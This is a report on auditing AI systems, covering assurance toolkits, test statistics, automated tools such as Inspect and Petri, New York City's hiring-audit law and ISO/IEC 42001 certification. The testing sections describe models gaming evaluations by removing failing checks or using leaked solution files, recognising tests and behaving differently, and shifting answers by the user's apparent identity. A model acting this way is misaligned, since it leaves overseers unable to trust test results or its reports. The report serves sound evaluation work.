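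A second project, led by researchers at Bristol and Antwerp, produced a transparency toolkit for firms with fewer than 250 employees and less than £50 million in annual turnover. The team had planned separate toolkits for the UK and the EU, but merged them because British firms also had to comply with EU rules. They wanted to give simple advice, but "transparency" meant different things in different sectors. The toolkit therefore has a short set of questions and recommended actions, supported by a more detailed interactive report, and includes a stage at which the firm decides whom it wants to be transparent to and why. Keeping it up to date was harder because the law and the technology kept changing and the team lacked the capacity to revise it continuously. They proposed a chatbot that would tailor the advice to each firm, and hoped to test it with 20 to 30 firms if they could find the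 money.

RAi UK's white paper concludes that most current toolkits are not truly demand-driven. Their makers want to advance responsible AI and often build them with little input from users, who may be unsure what they need. The paper gives several reasons why firms ignore the toolkits. A manager may not know which of many similar toolkits to choose, or may fear that new regulation will soon make it obsolete. Small firms lack time and expertise, and a firm that never sees a regulator enforce the rules against similar companies feels little pressure to use one.

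These conclusions come from an online workshop in April 2025, not from a survey of toolkit users. The paper also exempts RAi UK's own two projects from the criticism. The exemption has some basis, since RAKE worked with the people who would use the cards. Another RAi UK project, *RAISE Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa*, wrote its guidelines after workshops with small firms in fields such as health, law and journalism. But RAi UK was judging its own work, and involving users in writing a toolkit does not guarantee that it will be used.

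### Box-ticking

Critics of toolkits worry that they let a company look responsible without changing anything. RAi UK warns of "a side industry of superficial compliance" and compares it to greenwashing. For example, a vendor asked for proof of responsible AI could fill in a form for the customer and leave the product as it was. Questions about processes, like many of those in AI Verify, are especially easy to satisfy, because a company that reports a twice-yearly fairness review might spend only ten minutes on each one. Some respondents to DSIT's consultation similarly said that the quality of a review matters more than its frequency.

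It is unclear how often this happens with AI toolkits. RAi UK supports the charge mainly with research on corporate governance and environmental reporting, and does not count cases in AI. The reported benefits are no better established. Kainos's managers said the cards made their teams reflect, and respondents told DSIT that its questions could help organisations find gaps, but these are the opinions of people who had agreed to take part. The toolkits still have some value. The tagging tool might have been abandoned much earlier, and at lower cost, if someone had asked its future users whether they wanted it, and a deck of cards would have been enough to prompt that question.

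For an auditor, the criticism that documentation is box-ticking applies more to some documents than others. A team can fill in a checklist the night before an audit, but a decision registry kept for a year, with names, dates and reasons, is much harder to invent afterwards. The auditor can also check the registry against emails, test results and people's memories. A document's length is a poor guide to its quality, particularly now that a language model can write a fluent risk assessment in a minute. RAi UK is also concerned that if AI used to automate assurance learns from toolkits with little evidence behind them, it could multiply their faults.

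Even a ticked box with no explanation can be useful if somebody follows it up. For example, if the benefits office has ticked "yes, for all" beside the question about monitoring fairness, the auditor can ask to see last month's results for the Spanish service.

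## Software tests and what their results show

Last month's results for the Spanish service would come from a test run, in which someone gives the chatbot a set of inputs, records the outputs and scores them. Free software now automates most of this, but the score still depends on many human choices, and an auditor who does not know those choices cannot interpret the score.

### A test run, step by step

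In its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining the behaviour precisely before picking a test. To test whether its chatbot passes claimants to a caseworker when they describe violence at home, the county has to decide, for example, whether "I can't go back to the flat" counts as describing violence, and whether giving out a helpline number counts as passing someone on.

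The evaluator then collects inputs. Messages from the chatbot's logs are closest to real use, but very few may mention violence. Staff or a language model can write more, though their messages may be tidier than what a frightened person types on a phone.

During the run, the evaluator records the model's version, the company serving it, the instructions and settings, and the version of the test code. The same model can have different abilities when different companies serve it, and its answers can vary even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should remove randomness. NAAIMES therefore suggests running each question several times, after a small run to catch bugs. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's score should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. The guide lists failing to keep the two sets separate among the most common and consequential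 mistakes.

A simple rule can score the hand-over by checking whether the system opened a case for a caseworker. Rules work less well for free text. Judging whether an answer about housing support is correct usually requires a person, or another AI model with a written marking scheme.

The last step is to report the score with its uncertainty. For the chatbot's 86% on 200 Spanish questions, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14/200), about 2.5 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 91%. Asking the same 200 questions ten times each would give a steadier score on those questions but reveal little about how the chatbot would do on others. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluators for confusing accuracy on the test questions with accuracy on other questions, according to a summary by Future Ethics. They propose statistical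 models that estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

*Inspect* is an open-source testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit Meridian Labs. It divides a test into three parts: a dataset holds the questions and ideal answers, a "solver" obtains the system's response, and a "scorer" grades it. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. It also logs every task, so an auditor can reread individual conversations instead of relying on the average score.

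Singapore's Project Moonshot combines benchmarks, which the AI Verify Foundation likens to exam questions, with red teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The county could write a short piece of code to connect Moonshot to its whole chatbot service and then load its own questions. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is also adding the tests from its starter kit for language-model applications to Moonshot. Neither Inspect nor Moonshot requires access to the model's inner workings.

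### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the evaluator sends 300 messages describing violence and the chatbot passes on every one. The chatbot may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

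This is close to 3/n when n is large, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would mean in 10,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 tests with no failures, the chatbot could still be failing up to about 1% of people. A single failure among the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the county would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, more than it could pay people to mark.

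Even these figures assume a well-designed test. If the evaluator wrote ten messages and had a language model reword each one 30 times, the run might provide little more evidence than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. If the vendor had repaired the chatbot using the same 300 messages, a second run with no failures would be weak evidence of how it handles other messages. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 2%.

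The bound can be far too low when real use differs from the test. Suppose all 300 messages were in English, but one in five claimants who report violence writes in Spanish. If the chatbot failed all the Spanish speakers, the overall failure rate could be as high as 21% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1%). Another 3,000 English tests would barely change that figure. People who want to misuse a system create a similar mismatch, because they look for inputs that make it fail and then repeat them.

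### Weak slices

Researchers call a group of inputs with an unusually high error rate a weak slice. Spanish messages were a weak slice for the county's chatbot, and Spanish messages about a recently changed rule might be a worse one. An evaluator can directly test a slice they have thought of, but finding the slices nobody has thought of is the bigger problem.

Fraunhofer IAIS, the institute behind the German catalogue of criteria, has worked on this for years. In 2023, it described ScrutinAI, a tool that helps testers search for weaknesses, for example by checking whether a medical model detects every kind of abnormality in CT scans equally well. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates much of this search for image models.

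The method starts with a list of attributes that matter for safety or fairness, such as age, clothing colour or whether the person is partly hidden. A second AI model labels every test image with these attributes. People check 60 images per attribute to see how often the labels are right, and the software uses the result to correct its error estimates. It then searches single attributes and pairs of attributes for groups with high error rates, and ranks these groups by error and size.

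The researchers tested it on a model that had to recognise people in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The model was right 94% of the time, but it was wrong on 69% of the women wearing hats, probably because it treated the hat as the main object. These women appeared in about 1.5% of the photographs but accounted for about 18% of the errors.

Correcting for bad labels raised the estimated error rate for this slice from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true figure. The labelling model had put more than twice as many photographs in the slice as belonged there, and the extra ones were mostly easier.

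Gannamaneni and colleagues also tested three models that detect pedestrians. One failed on about 6% of pedestrians overall but on an estimated 22% in its worst slice, which contained 14% of all pedestrians. For two of the three models, the weak slices repeatedly involved skin colour, clothing colour and being partly hidden. An auditor who saw only the overall failure rate could not have identified these weaknesses.

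This kind of search finds only weaknesses that involve the listed attributes, so it would have missed the hats if nobody had listed them. It also produces false alarms. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 162 slices, counting single attributes and pairs, and if each slice had a 5% chance of looking weak by luck, about eight would. An auditor should therefore check any suspicious slice on fresh data. Even a real weakness may have a different cause from the one its label suggests. For example, poor lighting could explain some of the failures on dark clothing.

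Text needs similar checks. Lukas Bieringer of the testing company QuantPi told CORDIS, the EU's research information service, that the first problem in a generative system is usually inconsistency, where answers change with the phrasing, language or context of a request. For the county, useful attributes might be the claimant's language, the type of benefit and how clearly the message is written.

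### Validity and contaminated tests

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it does. A multiple-choice exam on benefit rules would show whether the chatbot knows the rules, but claimants need it to work out which rule applies from a muddled description of their lives. NAAIMES asks evaluators to justify the link between a test and the ability it is meant to measure, and to consider whether the result will hold in real conditions. The guide also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. The hand-over test has this weakness because its scoring rule records whether the system opened a case but not whether a caseworker rang back in time.

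Methods for building valid tests are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, said in early 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. That would suit the benefits office better than choosing a public benchmark for its popularity.

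Contamination is another problem with public benchmarks. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. The county should therefore keep its test questions private, even if it publishes its criteria. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST set up a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

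A model can also find a shortcut during the test. NAAIMES gives examples such as searching for the answers online, removing a check that keeps failing and using a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can switch off internet access where the task does not need it, but they also have to read transcripts, because a shortcut may look like success in the final score.

### When an AI marks the answers

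AI graders are cheap and fast, but their mistakes can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the chatbot answers 92% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones. The reported score will be 96%, above the county's claim of 95%.

The usual safeguard is to compare the grader with people on a sample of answers. In this example, a typical random sample of 100 answers would contain eight wrong ones, and the grader would catch four. The grader and the human markers would agree on 96 of the 100 answers, even though the grader missed half the errors. The auditor should therefore check what share of the wrong answers the grader caught, and may need to add known wrong answers to the sample to get a reliable figure.

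The choice of grading model also matters. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator chooses another grader. A model that gets a benefit rule wrong may well mark its own wrong answer as correct. NAAIMES recommends validating AI graders against human judgements and suggests using several graders or marking schemes.

### AI agents that do the probing

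Some newer tools also use AI to write the test conversations, such as Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. As Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains, a person supplies a short description of a scenario, and an "auditor" model invents a user, sets the scene and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on up to 38 built-in qualities, such as flattery or deception, and cites the messages that support each score. Petri includes more than 170 scenarios. Its makers call each run an audit, but as accountants use the word, a run supplies evidence for an audit.

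In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 scenarios on each model with two different auditor models. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour. The scores therefore don't show how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use. In a separate post, Anthropic also advises caution about failure rates from a deliberate search for failures.

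### Models that react to the tester

Some models can detect when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, responded to a clumsy test of political flattery with "I think you're testing me". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate its safety.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting them and adding a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor model. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. Anthropic had worked from cases in which a model openly mentioned being tested, and had no firm evidence on how far unspoken awareness fell. After the changes, some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed the better-hidden temptations, so a lower score did not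 necessarily mean better behaviour. According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri has an add-on that can run tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software.

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In a study that the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models saw each identity in an email address and a short note about the user. None of the four tasks depended on who the user was. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to requests that might be harmful.

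The differences were small on average. Prominent people in AI received predictions with 1.4 percentage points less confidence in the dilemmas than ordinary users did, and grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individuals made a larger difference. For one well-known AI researcher, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The invented colleagues had a weaker effect than the prominent figures, so the employer's name did not explain the whole effect. In a further test of the well-known researcher's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 models became less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

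These shifts would be hard to notice by reading a model's written reasoning. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. The results probably overstate how widespread the effect is, because the researchers expanded the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that had not. The study also mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they respond to fixed prompts, not how well they do important work.

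The name and account an auditor uses may affect the test results. If the benefits office's auditor tests the chatbot while logged in under the audit firm's email address, the answers may differ from those a claimant would get. The auditor can check by sending the same questions from several kinds of account. AI graders need the same check, because the grades in the study also changed with who the user appeared to be. Detailed marking schemes removed the difference in three of the four cases that Zhong and colleagues tried.

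### Consistency and shared faults

Automated auditing makes it easier to compare models. Two human testers may ask different questions and give up at different points, whereas Petri can start every model from the same scenarios and score them all by the same criteria. The evaluator can repeat the run after each update, and anyone with the logs can look for mistakes.

The same standardisation can spread mistakes. If one audit firm misunderstands a benefit rule, only its own clients suffer, but if the same mistake is in a grader that every firm uses, all of their audits will miss the same wrong answers. The firms' agreement will then seem to confirm that their results are correct.

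Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of serious failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one in a thousand serious failures. If they always miss the same failures, the figure is one in ten. Judges from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

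Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as neutral. This deals with one conflict of interest, but users may still choose judge models made by the companies whose products they are testing. Petri's scenarios are also public, so they could end up in training data, and a developer could tune a model to do well on them.

Automated auditing provides the strongest evidence when it finds a failure, because a person can check the transcript. For example, a reader can confirm that a chatbot ignored a description of violence, even if the tool that flagged it is unreliable. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the auditor model's prompts may not have triggered a failure or the judge model may have missed one. Evaluators can at least measure how often the judge misses failures by adding transcripts with known failures to the set it reviews.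 If it misses 12 out of 100, the report should include that figure next to the clean result.

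## How New York City's bias audits of hiring tools work

New York City's required audit of hiring software is much simpler than these tests because the auditor needs only applicant counts and basic division. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues, describes the law as the first in the world to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

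### From the job advert to the published result

An insurance company in Manhattan might license software that reads applications for claims clerk jobs and recommends whom to interview. The company first has to decide whether the law covers this software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the insurer's recruiters give the recommendation no more weight than an applicant's experience, the law does not apply.

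If the law applies, the insurer needs an independent auditor. Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool is ineligible. So is anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

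The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's real use. These can come from several employers, who may have been hiring for quite different jobs. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the department has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. Nobody may guess applicants' race or sex from their names or use software to infer it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

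Before using the tool, an employer must post a summary of the audit results on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool. It must tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that a tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation, if either is available, but the rule does not require the employer to offer an alternative. Penalties run from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023).

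### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If the software recommends 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interview, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

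People often compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, a guideline from federal employment regulators under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The insurer's 0.75 would fall short. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duties under this law and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio also doesn't account for how well qualified the applicants are, and it can conflict with other measures of fairness.

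Some tools give every applicant a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 30 of 80 women in a sample score above the median, their scoring rates are 60% and 37.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.625.

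This version can miss a disparity when an employer's cut-off isn't the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the insurer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

### Small groups and missing answers

The ratio doesn't show how many people it is based on. With 100 men and 80 women, software that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap as large as the insurer's about one time in six by chance. With ten times as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

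The effect is stronger in the smallest groups. In one example in the department's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. Because the limit is a percentage, the auditor may be allowed to omit a larger group in one audit but not a smaller group in another. In the first example, which has more than 2,500 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for all 41 Native American applicants. The rule's second example has only 168 applicants, so a group of four exceeds the limit. Three of the four score above the median, a rate that ties for the highest. If the fourth had too, every other ratio in that part of the audit would have dropped by about a quarter.

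A separate problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much a ratio could change if all these applicants belonged to one group. The table applies their method to the insurer, with 20 applicants of unknown sex and the men's rate held at 40%.

| Assumption about the 20 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
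|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 24/80 = 30% | 0.75 |
| All women, none selected | 24/100 = 24% | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 44/100 = 44% | 1.10 |

In the last row, women would be the most-selected group, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.91. The insurer could narrow the range because it knows how many of the 20 unknown applicants the software selected. If it selected eight, the women's ratio could only be between 0.65 and 0.91. The law requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them were selected.

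### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

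Wright and colleagues had earlier reported that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Readers therefore learn little from a single low ratio until they check the size of the group.

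Missing data could change many of the results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

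Some of the audits contained almost no information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another, every group in the test data had the same selection rate. Other employers' reports appeared to repeat results from the same underlying analysis, so a reader could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted them. More than half of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition. These ratios arose because auditors had chosen different comparison groups from the one the law specifies.

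Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and some feared that the law's loose wording would let companies cherry-pick. The audit firm Eticas had similar problems when it built software to automate these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the issues that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

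### The employers that published nothing

Researchers could not find posted audits for most of the employers they checked. Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among the 391 employers they studied. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They also found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

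These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer that has posted nothing might not use such software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had put some employers off using the tools even without enforcement.

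The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Its auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts Local Law 144 audits.

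The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. This showed that the department was missing faults in published audits. The review could not show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published one.

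The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, conduct closer reviews and make more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

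After that reply, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and the mayor has since given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department is now better able to check hiring audits, but these changes affect its work as a whole and do not establish that it has become stricter about Local Law 144.

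### Which remedy fits which cause

The published audits reveal little because of the metric they use, so stricter enforcement alone would produce more audits with the same faults. Auditors would need to calculate ratios at the cut-offs employers use, show the uncertainty from small groups and missing answers, and separate each employer's data from the pool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend most of these changes. A legal pass mark of 0.8 would be a poor substitute, since a fair tool could easily fail on one of 23 ratios by chance. Requiring employers to investigate and explain low ratios would make more sense, as long as the group is large enough for the ratio to be meaningful.

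Employers' discretion probably accounts for part of the shortage of audits, which the metric cannot explain. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version let employers argue that a human makes the decision. A broader definition would remedy this. Connecticut's, in a law that takes effect in October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. But the law requires employers to notify people about the tools and does not require bias audits, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

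Weak enforcement probably accounts for the rest. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that one was used. A system that relies on complaints is therefore least likely to catch employers that disclose nothing. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a covered tool, and that the regulator publish all audits in one place. Registration would make late or missing renewals easy to spot, but an employer that considered itself exempt would still not register.

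Nobody yet knows how much of the shortage comes from the definition and how much from enforcement. The department could find out by taking a random sample of employers that have posted no audit, asking what software they use and watching how their recruiters use it. If most recruiters treat the output as one factor among many, the city needs a broader definition. If they mostly follow the software's recommendations, the department already has the power to fine their employers.

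## Certificates and conformity assessment

Certification includes oversight of the auditors themselves, which New York's hiring law lacks. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European Union requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a related legal procedure, conformity assessment, before putting those systems on the market.

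### Who stands behind a certificate

Suppose the vendor of the county's chatbot sends the benefits office an ISO 42001 certificate. ISO wrote the standard but does not certify anyone. A certification body, usually a private company, audited the vendor and issued the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the United States, checked that the certification body was competent and impartial.

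The vendor has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, as UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains. The certifier has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all types of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 when they assess certifiers (ISO, 2025).

According to Sensiba, an American certifier, ANAB granted its first accreditation for 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO published 42006. The earliest accredited certifiers qualified before they had any AI-specific rules to meet. A company can sell 42001 certificates without accreditation, so the benefits office should look up the certifier on the accreditation body's public list.

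### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, stage by stage

NABCB, India's accreditation body, assesses certifiers with a long checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces many clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. The checklist shows what would happen at the chatbot vendor.

The vendor first writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls that apply to it and defines the scope of the certificate. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks. Otherwise the vendor could leave out, say, the team that updates the benefit rules.

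In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, to find out whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. They report any concerns that could become formal findings, and the vendor gets time to deal with them. If the vendor has no procedure for testing model updates, for example, the certifier may postpone or cancel the next stage.

In stage 2, the auditors visit the vendor, sometimes doing part of the work remotely, and check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview people, watch them work and examine a sample of records. Suppose the vendor requires a second person to approve every change to the chatbot. A small sample of last year's changes could miss the few that had no approval, so the auditors must tell the vendor, and state in their report, that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

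If auditors find an unapproved change, they record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement, together with the evidence. They must not suggest its cause or a solution. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing the certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it cannot verify this within six months. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the vendor's plan to correct it, so a newly certified vendor may still have known faults.

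People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third. A surveillance audit can be narrower than the original, but it always covers complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the regular audits.

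The auditors are checking how the vendor handles new versions of the model. That procedure probably changes less often than the model itself, so yearly visits are more reasonable here than for a test of the model, where they would be too rare.

The audit report is confidential, though the certifier will normally confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, which standard it is for and what it covers. The benefits office would not learn about the unapproved changes unless the vendor told it.

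### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO (2025) says it wrote 42006 because auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge and clear rules. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. Auditors also need recent experience of auditing management systems, which can come from other fields, such as information security.

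One year is little preparation for judging how a company tests for bias, but the standard partly makes up for this by setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. Together, its members must understand risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. A team leader normally needs experience of at least three 42001 audits, but three information-security audits can count instead during a transition period that runs into 2027.

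The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter, although the client still chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits under another name or outsource the certification audit. It can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. It must have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' revenue.

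### What a 42001 certificate does not cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an organisation's system for managing AI meets the standard, but not that any of the organisation's models is safe, accurate or fair. ISO (2023) describes the standard as setting requirements for an AI management system "within the context of an organization".

The chatbot could therefore get 14% of its Spanish answers wrong while the vendor's certificate remained valid. The auditors would ask whether the vendor has a procedure for testing accuracy, follows it and acts on poor results, but they would not have to run the test themselves. They must determine whether the management system has met its objectives, so the Spanish errors would matter if the vendor had set a target of 95% accuracy in each language. But the vendor chooses the objectives, and could instead have promised to answer complaints within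 ten days.

To prevent misunderstandings, the certification clauses that NABCB reproduces require the certifier to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. Under these clauses, an audit of this kind is also not a legal compliance audit. A product certifier can use a 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work, but it would have to assess the product under a separate scheme.

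### Adding tests of the agent: AIUC-1 with SOC 2

SOC 2 is one of two other kinds of assessment that American companies can now combine. A licensed independent accountant examines an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and issues a report, not a certificate. The AICPA, the professional body that sets the SOC 2 criteria, has proposed changes to them and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

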